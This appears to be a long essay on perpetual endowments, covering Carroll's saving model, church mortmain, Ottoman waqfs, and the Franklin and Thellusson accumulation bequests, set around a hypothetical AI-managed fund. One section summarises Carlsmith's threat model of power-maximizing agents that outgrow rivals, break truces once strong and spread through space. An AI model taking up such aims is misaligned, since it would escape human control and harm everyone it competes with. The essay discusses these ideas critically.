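One more unit of consumption adds about 1/c² to utility, and one more unit of wealth adds about 1/(w + 100). The household consumes until the two are equal, or spends everything if even the last unit adds more when consumed than when kept. Because 1/c² falls much faster, rich households soon reach a point where they would rather keep their remaining wealth than consume more.

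| Lifetime resources | Consumes | Keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | nothing | 0% |
| $2 million | $1.05 million | $0.95 million | 48% |
| $10 million | $1.37 million | $8.63 million | 86% |
| $100 million | $3.27 million | $96.73 million | 97% |

Every household in the table has the same tastes, though the first looks like an ordinary life-cycle saver and the last looks like a miser. The miser isn't making a mistake, because it wanted to die with $97 million. This differs from mindless accumulation because reminding the household of its purpose would change nothing.

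Carroll allows for a second reading, in which unspent wealth brings its owner something else, such as power or social status. That would have the same practical effect on saving. A rich donor whom every minister agrees to see benefits from her fortune each year that she keeps it. She may enjoy that access very much, but the money isn't being used to build, say, a hospital.

Putting wealth in the utility function also helps with other puzzles. *Utility from Accumulation* (Kaplow 2009) applies the idea to whether people give to family and charity during life or at death, and to how much of their wealth they turn into annuities, which pay an income for life in return for a lump sum. An annuity suits somebody who saves in order to consume, since it removes the risk of outliving the money, but not somebody who likes having the lump sum. Such a person also has a reason to put off every gift until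 death, even a gift to a cause she supports.

There are more ordinary explanations. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, also found that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share, but they thought bequests and precaution could explain it. Precaution includes saving for medical bills. Someone who keeps money because she might need ten years of nursing care may die suddenly and leave a fortune she never meant to leave. Business owners may also hold on to their wealth because they can't consume the value of a company without selling some of it and giving up some control.

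Economists disagree on whether the rich save at a higher rate at all. The journal version of *Do the Rich Save More?* acknowledges a serious challenge from several late-1990s studies, which estimated that wealth was a roughly constant multiple of income across lifetime-income groups, a pattern consistent with rich and poor saving at similar rates.

These explanations make different predictions. If people hold on to wealth for their heirs, people without children should run it down faster. Research from 1986 that Francis cites found no significant difference between wealthy old people with children and those without. That counts against heirs as the main motive. But a childless person may want to leave money to a niece or a university, and it is hard to tell intended bequests from accidental ones. If people hold on to wealth because they fear medical bills, those with good insurance should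 spend more of it.

Precaution probably explains much of the saving by comfortable households but little of the saving by the richest, because a fortune of $100 million far exceeds what a nursing home could cost. Carroll's claim is about the richest, so he and Dynan's team could both be right about different people. Wanting wealth for its own sake, or for power, is therefore a serious possibility for an owner like Ruth, but the evidence doesn't establish that this is the usual motive.

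### Owners with nothing to spend it on

Unlike the savers in Carroll's model, who still consume something, the locusts Carlsmith describes only want to grow, so no treaty to slow down can appeal to them.

Carlsmith compares cooperating with a locust to cooperating with a leopard, or with a program that always betrays its partner. A power maximizer might presumably still keep a truce as long as fighting would slow it down more than peace would. But the truce would have to let it grow, and it would have every reason to break the truce once it had grown enough to win.

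It may seem unlikely that anybody would want this, and Carlsmith partly agrees. He admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can search all possible values for ones that would beat yours, while the process that produces real competitors may never lead to those values. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, and similarly there may be no one set of values that wins everywhere.

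Owners who start with other aims can become pure power maximizers. Money, territory and influence are useful for almost any purpose, and people can come to value useful things for their own sake. Carlsmith thinks this may be a competitive advantage, in which case competition selects for it. Suppose a hundred owners start out saving for hospitals or schools, and a few gradually stop caring about anything but the fund. Those few have no reason to spend, so their funds outgrow the rest. Eventually they hold most of the wealth, even though most of the original owners never changed their aims.

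A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that the first power maximizers will be half-hearted, and that we will have to decide what to do about them before any pure one appears. Carlsmith replied that the same reasoning about limiting competition applies to half-hearted maximizers as well as pure ones.

Limiting competition is also frightening. It could mean forbidding certain kinds of agent, or capping military power and the settlement of space, and whoever enforced the limits would need a lot of control over everybody else. Carlsmith is reminded of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. A commenter on the talk thinks power maximizers are less dangerous than they look. He puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, so ignoring power maximizers would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That would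 still be a large loss, and the estimate is a guess about the physics of wars that nobody has fought.

### Would their world be so bad?

Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" because it prejudges the question. His agents aren't mindless. They have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably keep getting smarter and learning more. One questioner suggested that a superintelligence could release a blight in each new galaxy and let it spread. Carlsmith accepts that something stupid could win locally, but expects that intelligence would be an advantage if there were clever opponents to fight.

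If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, a universe of power maximizers would be full of it, but nobody knows whether it does. Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that pleasure would also come with such minds. He points out that missiles aren't especially beautiful, in response to people who say that beauty is only good function, like the build of a gazelle. Cooperation might survive among the strong because it is useful to them, but they would have no obvious reason to be nice to the weak.

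Such a world might at least be varied. A universe of paperclips seems dreary partly because it is so repetitive, whereas competitors who keep adapting to one another could produce something more like an ecosystem. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about it as they feel about nature now, which some find wonderful and others horrifying. He still thinks a very bad outcome from unlimited competition is plausible enough that nobody should just go ahead with it. His doubts also don't help Ruth much, because a galaxy full of brilliant, conscious competitors may be better than an empty one without being what she was saving for.

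### The accelerationists

Some people openly want expansion. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism is heading towards power maximization, with agents that value for its own sake what used to be a means, and that we can already see this tendency in society without any new machine. Land also believes in what he calls the will to think, the idea that an intelligence must go on thinking, so he is an awkward example of somebody with no purpose. Carlsmith rejects the worship of power, but he is interested in the idea that the growth of knowledge could be worth wanting for itself, and he notices how close that comes to his locusts.

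Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a related but more cheerful movement. A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it in a tweet in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from physics. They write that life emerged through "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings and preserve itself.

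Jezos gave a more personal account in a group conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He had worked in physics and said his view of the universe had pulled him out of nihilism, the feeling that nothing has a point if everything ends in heat death. He and his friends bonded over mocking AI safety and the people who, as they saw it, want to control everybody's lives and so hold civilisation back. Their core principle was that they wanted civilisation to advance.

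A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a forum discussion, objects that even if the universe tends to increase entropy as fast as possible, it doesn't follow that we should help. In the critic's experience, accelerationists don't answer this objection but say that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. If so, they are predicting what will happen, and people can accept that prediction without wanting it to come true.

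Jezos may not be a power maximizer. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends him against the charge that he would be happy for AI to kill everyone, saying he thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. A power maximizer wouldn't care about the loss of consciousness. The commenter says the disagreement is instead about whether markets by their nature keep AI aligned. An owner who believes they do can sincerely want conscious beings to flourish and still give her AI the same order as a power maximizer would, because she expects growth to benefit them and sees no need for a release condition.

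## Church land in Europe and the waqf in the Islamic world

An owner who sees no need for a release condition has many predecessors. For centuries, Christians and Muslims gave land to religious bodies with orders to keep it forever. Unlike Ruth, who wants her wealth to accumulate, these donors wanted the income spent every year on prayers, schools, hospitals or soup kitchens, and they tried to fix those purposes permanently.

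### Land that never came back

In medieval England, landowners held their land from a lord, and ultimately from the king. The lord collected a payment when an heir took over, and kept the estate's profits for some years if the heir was a child. If the tenant committed treason, the king took the land. A monastery could not die, inherit as a child or commit treason, so the lord and the king lost these sources of income once it owned the land. Because such land brought the lord as little as if a dead person held it, lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand".

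Monasteries also tended to keep the land they acquired, because church law made it hard to sell. As an invented example, suppose donors give the church 0.2% of the remaining private land each year and none of it ever returns to the market. The church then owns about 18% of the country after a century and about 45% after three. A body that receives land and never parts with it can therefore become enormous without reinvesting any of its income.

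Kings tried to stop this. Edward I's statute of 1279 forbade gifts of land to religious bodies, and a statute of 1290 stopped tenants from creating new layers of tenancy beneath them, which had also deprived lords of their dues. But the Crown sold licences in mortmain, each allowing a particular gift. Some donors avoided the ban by giving land to friends who held it for a monastery's benefit.

Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, much of which the Crown soon sold. In 1736 Parliament barred people from leaving land to charity in their wills, because it worried that dying people were giving away what their families expected to inherit. A donor now had to sign the land away at least a year before death, and so bear some of the loss personally. Restrictions of this kind stayed in English law until 1960, alongside the rule against perpetuities, which limited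 how long private owners could tie up property.

### Turgot's case against founders

French kings had passed restrictions of their own, including a severe one in 1749. In 1757 Turgot, a young official who later ran the country's finances, attacked perpetual endowments in his *Encyclopédie* article *Fondation*. He wrote that a founder wants the effect of his will to last forever, and that even a well-meaning founder rarely knows enough to deserve this. He pointed to asylums for repentant prostitutes, which admitted only women who could prove that they had led a debauched life.

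Even if the founder chose well, his employees won't share his zeal for long. Somebody who enters a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, but the people who work there chat over the groans of the patients. A guaranteed income makes this worse, because employees receive it whether or not they do the job properly. Inspectors don't help much, since they get lazy too and would need inspecting themselves.

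Foundations may also run short of money. Many old ones depended on fixed payments that had lost nearly all their value, as rulers put less silver in the coins and silver itself became cheaper. They stayed open, but Turgot complained that a hospital in this position got rid of sickbeds and went on paying its chaplains.

His last objection is that needs change, and this applies even if the staff stay devoted and the money holds its value. Europe was still covered with leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared, much as Ruth's AI might go on building wards for an eradicated disease. Turgot explained that such places survive because some people live off them, reformers take years to agree on what to do with the property, and nobody admits for a long time that a foundation has become useless.

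A loyal AI would avoid some of these problems. It wouldn't become hardened to patients' suffering, and if money ran short it would presumably cut spending on chaplains before it cut beds. But if a founder's orders allowed a hospital to treat only lepers, the AI couldn't do much once there were few lepers left to treat.

Turgot concluded that the state could redirect or abolish old foundations, because he saw no reason why short-sighted individuals should be able to bind people not yet born to their whims. He added that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tombstone, people would have had to knock the tombstones down to find land for crops. He preferred voluntary subscriptions, in which living people pool their money for a particular need and stop when the need ends. The people of Bayeux had formed an association like this, which found work for beggars who could work and gave alms to those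 who couldn't. If the organisers of a subscription wasted the money, the subscribers would stop paying.

They might also stop paying because they had lost interest, and the defence of endowments begins roughly with that risk. In November 1789 the French National Assembly put all church property at the disposal of the nation, and promised in return to pay for worship, the clergy and poor relief. The state was nearly bankrupt and soon issued paper money backed by the land. Edmund Burke, the best-known critic of the seizure, replied in 1790 that bodies which never die are especially useful to a statesman whose plans may take more than a lifetime. The members of a religious house couldn't turn its estate into private fortunes, and Burke thought a capable government would have found a use for such an institution before breaking it up.

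Turgot judges a foundation only by its public utility, as *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* points out. Burke could have accepted that standard, since they differ over who is more likely to misjudge what is useful, a founder who can't see the future or a government that needs cash by the end of the year. Turgot has the stronger case on leper hospitals. But his argument assumes that the state will redirect endowments for the public good, and the Assembly had creditors to pay.

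### How a waqf worked

Islamic law developed its own form of perpetual endowment, the waqf, from about the middle of the eighth century. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran 2001) defines a waqf as a trust that a living man or woman sets up to provide a particular service forever, funded by assets that nobody may later sell. The founder's deed sets out the purpose, appoints the first trustee, or mutawalli (who can be the founder), and usually includes rules for choosing later trustees. The trustee hires the staff and spends the income on the beneficiaries, and a local judge settles disputes.

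A waqf could benefit almost anybody. Waqfs paid for mosques, soup kitchens, hospitals, a lighthouse on the Romanian coast, picnics for a guild, and the care of storks. By the end of the eighteenth century, waqf kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day.

Ordinarily even the founder couldn't change a waqf's purpose later. Some early jurists had allowed founders to take their property back, so Ottoman founders used a lawsuit to remove the doubt. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca 2010) describes one from 1676 in Bursa, a city in north-western Turkey. Mehmed Ali gave a trustee 50 grus, a silver coin, to lend at 10 or 11% a year, with the interest going towards an annual banquet for the poor. He then asked for his money back, the trustee refused, and they went to court, where the judge ruled that the waqf was irrevocable. Mehmed Ali presumably wanted this verdict, since such lawsuits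 were standard procedure.

According to Kuran, people went to court to give up control of their own money because private property wasn't safe. Sultans regularly confiscated it when they were short of funds, and officials who fell from favour could lose everything. But a waqf was sacred, so a ruler who seized one looked impious. The rule that stopped Mehmed Ali from getting his 50 grus back also made it harder for a sultan to take them.

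This made the waqf an excellent way to shelter family wealth. The founder of a family waqf could appoint himself trustee, often for 10 to 15% of the income, hire his relatives, and name his children as beneficiaries. He usually paid less tax. He could also avoid the Islamic inheritance rules, which reserve two thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares, and so favour one son over another or cut out his daughters. In return, society expected him to help people outside the family. One survey cited by Kuran found that only 7% of the Ottoman waqfs founded in the eighteenth century did nothing for outsiders. Another 75% were family waqfs that also devoted significant resources to other people, and 18% were purely charitable.

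In *Keeping while Giving*, Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024) studied waqf deeds that founders registered in Istanbul between 1453 and 1923, excluding the great foundations of sultans and high officials, which made up less than 3% of the total. The ordinary foundations mainly protected the founder's wealth and paid for prayers for his soul and those of his family. They seldom helped the poor, although admirers of the waqf tend to assume they did. The money still wasn't idle, because a founder who wanted prayers forever was receiving a service every year, at least by his own beliefs.

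### How much they owned

Kuran collects estimates of the land that waqfs held at various dates:

| Country | Date | Share held by waqfs |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1829 | about a third of all land |
| Algeria | mid-nineteenth century | half of farmland |
| Tunisia | 1883 | a third of farmland |
| Egypt | around 1923 | an eighth of cultivated land |
| Iran | around 1923 | a seventh of cultivated land |
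| Turkey | 1923 | three quarters of arable land |

Kuran estimates that waqfs controlled about a third of the Ottoman Empire's productive land in the late eighteenth century. He infers this from an estimate that the income of some 20,000 waqfs equalled a third of the state's revenue, assuming that farmers on waqf land and state land paid similar taxes. He calls the assumptions debatable but says that nobody disputes the order of magnitude. Adıgüzel and Kuran estimate that waqfs held between a quarter and a third of all real estate in many areas around 1800.

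The three-quarters figure for Turkey is hard to reconcile with that. Part of the difference may come from what counts as waqf land. According to Cizakca, much of it still legally belonged to the state after it became part of an endowment, so two careful people could count the same field differently.

The trend is clearer than the totals. Land that became waqf tended to stay waqf, so Kuran reasons that the waqf share must have been smaller in earlier centuries. Egyptian waqf land was still growing by about 20,000 feddans a year in the early 1920s, according to IslamicMarkets' *Waqf Crisis*, an unsigned course page. A feddan is slightly more than an acre.

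### The cash waqfs of Bursa

Mehmed Ali's banquet fund was a cash waqf, which owned money instead of land. In the sixteenth century, Ottoman jurists argued over whether a cash waqf could be perpetual, since a trustee can lose money much more easily than a field. Cizakca tried to settle the question by following the cash waqfs of Bursa through registers from 1555 to 1823, sampled about every twenty years. He found 2,688 entries for 761 separate waqfs, of which 148 (19%) lasted more than a century.

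A constant risk of about 1.6% a year, roughly half the invented risk to Ruth's fund, would produce that result. The real survival rate was probably better than 19%, because clerks often left out the district name, which Cizakca needed to trace a waqf from one register to the next. Also, no waqf founded after 1723 could complete a century before the registers ended. Nobody has made a similar count for waqfs that owned land and buildings, so it isn't known which side of the old argument was right.

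One of the Bursa funds helped residents of the Orhan Gazi district pay their taxes. In 1785 its trustee lent 2,729 grus, some of which came from other waqfs, to twenty people. He earned 257.5 grus in interest, spent 86.5 on the taxes, prayers, candles, his own pay and other costs, and added the other 171 to the capital.

This fund therefore reinvested two thirds of its income. If it did so every year, its capital would grow by about 6% a year and double in less than twelve years. So endowments didn't always spend all their income, and a trustee who liked to see the capital grow could partly follow Ruth's plan. But the residents got help with their taxes that year and could complain if it didn't arrive, whereas a fund that has never paid out has nobody expecting a payment.

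Cizakca thinks growth helped waqfs survive. In a sample of 36 of the 148 that lasted a century, he found that 29 had added to their original capital, through reinvestment or gifts from other waqfs. Growth could plausibly help, because a larger fund can absorb a few bad loans. But he doesn't compare these waqfs with the ones that disappeared, and a fund that lasts a hundred years has more chances to receive a gift.

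Rules about interest did much to limit the waqfs' growth. For moral and religious reasons, founders often capped the rate a trustee could charge, and no later trustee could lawfully raise it. All but four of 1,563 waqf accounts between 1667 and 1805 showed returns of 9 to 12%, while borrowers in Istanbul paid between 18 and 25% in the late seventeenth century. Moneychangers who could charge the market rate could easily outgrow the waqfs, much as Ruth's rival outgrows her.

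Trustees also noticed the gap. By the later eighteenth century some people managed several waqfs as a profession and borrowed from the funds in their care. In 1785 one trustee, Ahmet Efendi, earned 50.5 grus a year from six waqfs and had borrowed 79 grus from four of them. Cizakca suspects that men like him lent the money out at a higher rate and kept the difference, although the registers record only the borrowing. By about 1750 market rates in Istanbul had fallen close to those in Bursa, so this lending must have become less profitable.

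Funds elsewhere were also numerous and small. In Ottoman southeast Europe, Altay and Bulut (2024) found that the number of cash waqfs rose between the sixteenth and early twentieth centuries, while the capital in them tended to fall. Modern banks eventually replaced them as lenders.

### Getting round the deed

Kuran imagines a rich waqf that supports an inn for caravans. Two centuries later the trade route moves and the inn stands empty. The trustee can't spend the money on a port, or even on another inn along the new route, unless the founder thought to allow it. Jurists sensibly provided that the assets of a waqf that could no longer serve its purpose would go to the poor, but this rule took effect only once the original purpose had clearly failed.

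Many endowments have purposes that become outdated but can still be carried out. Some founders of mosques in Anatolia required the congregation to pray for the health of the reigning sultan, and some mosques were still doing so half a century after Turkey abolished the monarchy.

Trustees and judges found ways to relax the rules. With a judge's permission, a trustee could exchange a waqf's property for something more useful. He could also grant a long lease, which became important when fire destroyed a building the waqf couldn't afford to rebuild. Under the "double rent" system, a tenant paid a lump sum close to the property's full value, which the trustee used to rebuild, and then a small rent every year. An Ottoman law endorsed this system in 1611–12 after a series of fires in Istanbul. To attract tenants, the trustee might offer a lease of up to ninety years.

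The waqf had saved its building from ruin, but after ninety years it was no longer clear who owned it. Tenants gained the right to sell their leases, then to leave them to their children. The Turkish republic eventually let them buy the property outright, which ended the waqf's ownership.

Some historians take such devices as proof that the system was flexible. Kuran accepts that people broke the rules constantly but thinks the rules still did harm, because every adjustment took effort and might turn out to be illegal. Kuran (2013) adds that requiring a court's permission encouraged corruption, and generations of officials learned that they had to evade the law to do their job sensibly.

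An AI that guessed at a dead owner's wishes could move the money to the port, but nobody could tell it if it had guessed wrong.

### How states took control

Sacredness protected waqfs for a long time. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six Egyptian rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges mostly stopped them. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II had more success in the 1470s, when he took hundreds of villages from waqfs to pay for his army and public works, but the reaction was so strong that his son gave them back.

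By the nineteenth century the protection had weakened. Kuran argues that this was partly because waqfs had fixed purposes, which made them look like a poor way to run a modern city, so fewer people objected when governments took them. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the army corps that had limited his power, and put nearly all the empire's endowments under a new ministry. The ministry collected the endowments' income and paid it back to them to cover their needs. Later governments cut these payments to a quarter of the original amount and, to Cizakca's disgust, called them "aid". In 1954 the Turkish republic pooled the capital of the surviving cash waqfs to create a bank.

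Colonial governments did much the same. IslamicMarkets' *Waqfs* reports that the French took over waqf land in Algeria and then had to pay for religious services themselves, and that the confiscation of family waqfs in Tunisia led to riots. In Egypt the king treated the waqf ministry almost as a private office, and in the 1940s he moved several endowments under palace control. Army officers overthrew him in 1952, and within months the new government abolished family waqfs. The following year it gave the ministry power to spend charitable waqf income on purposes the founders hadn't chosen.

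Historians disagree about who lost from this. Cizakca stresses that waqfs had provided education, health care and welfare at no cost to the state. Adıgüzel and Kuran argue, in effect, that most waqfs served comfortable families and the clergy, so the poor had little to lose. Both could be right, because a few great foundations ran most of the famous soup kitchens while thousands of small ones paid for prayers.

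In almost every case, the founder had meant the endowment to last forever, and rulers with other plans for the money ended it. If Ruth left a fund that nobody inside it could redirect, a government could still seize it, but would have no particular reason to build the hospitals she wanted.

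## Benjamin Franklin's and Peter Thellusson's orders to accumulate after death

Waqf founders and the patrons of monasteries mostly wanted their money to pay for something every year, forever. Two men who died in the 1790s left orders much closer to Ruth's. Benjamin Franklin, the American printer and statesman, left two small funds to grow for two hundred years. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, left a huge fund to grow until every son and grandson alive at his death had died. Both men specified when the growth should stop, and forecasts exist of how much money there should have been by then, so we can compare the results with the plan.

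### Franklin's loans to young tradesmen

Franklin started his business in Philadelphia with money that two friends lent him, and he wanted to help other young men in the same way. In the *Codicil to his Will*, signed in June 1789, he left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and to Boston, where he was born. *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving* (American History, 2010) puts £1,000 at roughly $100,000 in 2008 money.

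Each city would lend the money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship there and had two respectable citizens to guarantee repayment. The largest loan allowed was £60. A man who borrowed £60 would repay £6 a year for ten years, plus interest on the remaining balance, which would total £16.50. The unpaid managers would then lend his repayments to somebody else. Unlike Ruth's fund, Franklin's could help people while it grew, because the interest came from the tradesmen it was helping.

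At 5% a year for a century, £1,000 becomes

1,000 × 1.05^100 = £131,501,

which Franklin wrote down as £131,000. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges, baths and pavements, and lend out the other £31,000 for another hundred years. He expected this to produce £4,061,000, which is exactly 31,000 × 131. Without his rounding it would be about £4,077,000, so his arithmetic was fine. The city would get £1,061,000 of the final sum and the state government £3 million. He didn't presume to plan any further ahead.

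The forecast assumes that every pound is always on loan, that every borrower repays, and that running the scheme costs nothing. Franklin admitted that he had perhaps flattered himself with a "vain fancy" in expecting the plan to run so long without interruption.

### Too few borrowers

Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, found that the managers in both cities failed to keep the money on loan to individuals, and that courts stepped in to stop abuses.

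Part of the reason is probably that fewer young men could meet Franklin's conditions, because factories replaced small workshops in the nineteenth century and fewer boys served a formal apprenticeship. But the plan would have run short of borrowers anyway. With a limit of £60 each, a fund of £131,000 needs between 3,000 and 4,000 borrowers at a time. A fund of £4 million needs more than 100,000, all of whom must have married and finished an apprenticeship before they turned 25. Franklin foresaw that Boston might have more money than it could lend, and let the managers offer some to other towns in Massachusetts, but a purpose that suits £1,000 can't necessarily absorb £4 million.

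Once there were too few borrowers, the managers could keep the money growing only by investing it elsewhere. Yenawine concludes that the two funds demonstrated the virtue of frugality but failed to promote industry, which was what Franklin cared about. This looks like a mild case of value drift, since the managers kept looking after the balance after they had mostly stopped using it for its intended purpose.

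By 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, according to Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site. Yenawine gives a combined total of $6.5 million for 1991. Franklin's forecast for the two funds comes to about $36 million at the exchange rate of his day, so together they reached 18% of it.

If each city spent the share that Franklin prescribed after the first century, the final balances imply growth of about 4.3% a year over the two centuries for Boston and about 3.8% for Philadelphia. Even Philadelphia missed Franklin's 5% by little more than one percentage point a year. The gap between the cities was only about half a percentage point a year, but over two hundred years it left Boston with more than twice as much. Billy Penn attributes Boston's larger balance to different management. The difference in management need not have been large, because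 a few more bad loans or idle years early on would have greatly reduced Philadelphia's balance by 1990.

### Who spent Franklin's money

Money from the first century helped to create a science museum in Philadelphia, as The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* recounts. The museum opened in 1934, more than forty years after the century ended. Boston's share helped to create a technical school, now the Benjamin Franklin Institute of Technology. Franklin had suggested public works such as bridges, baths and pavements, but he left the choice to the managers, and a technical school is arguably closer to his original aim than pavements would have been.

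Franklin had put no restrictions on the second payment, so in 1990 people had to decide what to do with it. Philadelphia's mayor, Wilson Goode, suggested a big party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A lawyer representing Benjamin Franklin's interests recommended helping recent graduates of the city's high schools instead, and a judge agreed. The state's share was about $1.7 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ben Franklin's Bequest Helps Students Pay for College*, the governor signed a law that split it between the museum and a group of community foundations.

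When the money became available in Massachusetts, the state had a two-year budget deficit of nearly $1 billion, according to the historical chapter *Bicentennial*, and its politics were bitterly partisan. The technical school claimed the whole $4.5 million under a 1958 state law, while the attorney general wanted to spread the money across the state. The courts sided with the school in 1994, according to Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*. If that is right, the dispute extended the 200-year plan by four years.

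### Thellusson's nine lives

Thellusson, from a Swiss banking family, arrived in London in 1760 and became one of the richest merchants in England. Part of his business was lending to Caribbean planters who relied on slave labour. He died in 1797, leaving about £600,000 after legacies to his wife and children. For comparison, the British government had borrowed £500,000 from the Bank of England in 1790.

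Thellusson ordered his trustees to invest the £600,000 in land and keep adding the income to it. They were to do this until the death of the last of his sons, grandsons and grandsons' children who were alive or in the womb when he died. There were nine, three sons and six grandsons, including unborn twins. After the last of them died, the trustees would divide the estate into three parts, one for the eldest male descendant of each son.

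Nobody alive at Thellusson's death could therefore receive any of the accumulated fund, as the Scottish Law Commission explains in a discussion paper on long-lasting trusts. Each of his sons did get £23,000 from him, including what he gave them while he was alive. But they could see an enormous fortune growing in the family's name, and the longer they lived, the longer any relative had to wait for it.

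The lowest forecast was that the fund would exceed £19 million, assuming growth of 5% a year and that the last of the nine would live another seventy years. On those assumptions £600,000 grows to about £18.3 million, so the forecaster probably started from a slightly larger sum. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, reports forecasts as high as £38.4 million.

People were alarmed because land brought political power. Rich men could buy seats in the House of Commons, and Thellusson's eldest son had already bought one. A family with £19 million in land might dominate whole counties and a good part of Parliament. Ruth has the same worry about her rival. Lord Hawkesbury told Parliament that so much property in one person's hands would endanger the state.

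Thellusson's family went to court nine months after the funeral. In 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal" that the family was right to try to overturn it. But he upheld it because English law let an owner tie up property for the lifetimes of people already living, and Thellusson had done no more than that. The House of Lords agreed in 1805, reasoning that an owner who could lawfully keep everyone from taking the property during those lifetimes could also order the income to accumulate in the meantime.

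### The Accumulations Act of 1800

Loughborough thought he could not make new law as a judge, so he took a bill to Parliament. He reported there that several lawyers already had instructions to draft similar wills, and the vote was 50 to 3.

Under the Act, an owner could order income to accumulate for only one of four periods:

- the owner's own lifetime;
- 21 years after the owner's death;
- the childhood of anybody alive or in the womb at the owner's death;
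- the childhood of anybody who would, as an adult, have been entitled to the income.

If an order broke these limits, the income went to whoever would have received it without the order. The Act made exceptions for paying debts, providing for children, and timber. It didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, although he had feared that Parliament would interfere and had pleaded against it in the will. If the 21-year limit had applied, his £600,000 could have grown to about £1.7 million at 5% interest, which was a very large fortune but not enough to threaten the state.

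The Act restricted people's power to make others go on saving after they died, but left them free to save as much as they liked while alive. Several American states passed similar laws, some stricter, and one Pennsylvania judge worried in 1849 that an accumulating trust might end up owning all the property in the state. Most of these restrictions have since been abolished, in England as recently as 2009.

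### What was left in 1859

The last of the nine, Thellusson's grandson Charles, died in February 1856. One of the three sons had left no male heir, so there were two shares instead of three. The family then argued about whether "eldest" meant the oldest person or the senior branch. The House of Lords decided for the senior branch in 1859, and the estate went to Lord Rendlesham and Charles Sabine Augustus Thellusson.

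Thellusson's estate ended up far smaller than anybody had predicted. The Scottish Law Commission quotes the legal historian George Keeton, who put it at little more than half a million pounds. Patrick Polden, who wrote a history of the will, says only that nearly sixty years of accumulation hadn't produced one million. The land that Charles Sabine Augustus received brought in £16,000 to £17,000 a year. If the other half earned about as much, and land returned 4% of its value, the whole estate was worth around £800,000. That fits Polden's statement better than Keeton's figure.

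Keeton blames the family and the lawyers for the shortfall, and there is plenty of evidence against the lawyers. Polden counts more than 950 court orders and at least 780 reports, at a total cost of about £150,000. In 1833, Parliament debated a bill to remove the estate from the supervision of the Court of Chancery. One member compared the lawyers to a sloth that strips a tree bare and then looks for another. Hansard records that law and management had already cost £178,827.

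But those costs are too small to account for most of the gap. They averaged about £5,000 a year. The forecasters had also assumed a return of 5%, whereas a later Lord Chancellor put the estate's income at Thellusson's death at nearly £20,000, which is only about 3.3% of £600,000. From these figures it is possible to work out roughly what the fund should have held after the 59 years it actually ran:

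| Assumption | £600,000 after 59 years |
|---|---|
| 5% a year, no costs | £10.7 million |
| 3.3% a year, no costs | £4.2 million |
| 3.3% a year, less £5,000 a year in costs | £3.3 million |
| Actual result | under £1 million |

On this reckoning, about two thirds of the shortfall comes from expecting too high a return. Recorded law and management costs explain about a tenth, or a sixth if the money could have earned 5%. Other losses must account for the remaining quarter or so. These shares are imprecise because the starting value is uncertain and the costs probably fell after 1833. Poor management may also have lowered the return, in which case its share is larger than the table suggests. But litigation alone clearly doesn't explain why the fund came to less than £1 million instead of £19 million.

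Some of the other losses came from letting the disinherited sons help run the estate. Seymour and Haggerty (2010), in *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall*, a study of the family's country house, report that the sons collected the rents in return for 5%. The eldest, Peter Isaac, tried to charge very high rents in County Durham against his surveyors' advice, with bad results, and his brother George spent extravagantly on buildings and repairs. All three sons borrowed from the trust to buy land for themselves, and Peter Isaac owed almost £79,000 in 1814. The loans carried 5% interest, so they may not have hurt the fund as long as the sons paid. One of the trustees, a nephew named Emperor Woodford, fled the country in 1809 after irregularities in his accounts.

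The estate also included a claim on a sugar plantation in Grenada, where the manager listed 35 enslaved people in 1817. The trustees sold it in 1820 for only £3,000 because they couldn't prove they had good title to the land.

Sitkoff adds that trust law long pushed trustees towards mortgages and bonds with fixed returns, and that court supervision brings extra fees. He also argues that an accumulating trust could end up with a disproportionate share of wealth only by outperforming all other investments, which he considers nearly impossible. This claim seems too strong, because a trust with average returns would still gain on owners who spend. Thellusson's fund failed to gain on them because it earned little and lost much of what it earned.

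An obedient AI could have avoided many of these losses, because it wouldn't have borrowed from the fund, taken a cut of the rents or fled abroad. Even at 3.3% a year, a fund without costs or losses would have grown sevenfold. The worry about Thellusson's will proved groundless partly because the people carrying it out did it so badly, so the outcome offers little reassurance about giving the same order to a competent AI.

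### Obedience, end dates and purposes

Thellusson's trustees followed their main instruction more closely than Franklin's managers did. They bought land and kept the capital from his children, even if the children found other ways to benefit. Franklin's managers saved the money as he had ordered but neglected his instruction to lend it to tradesmen. Lending took work, and a tradesman who never got a loan had no obvious way to complain.

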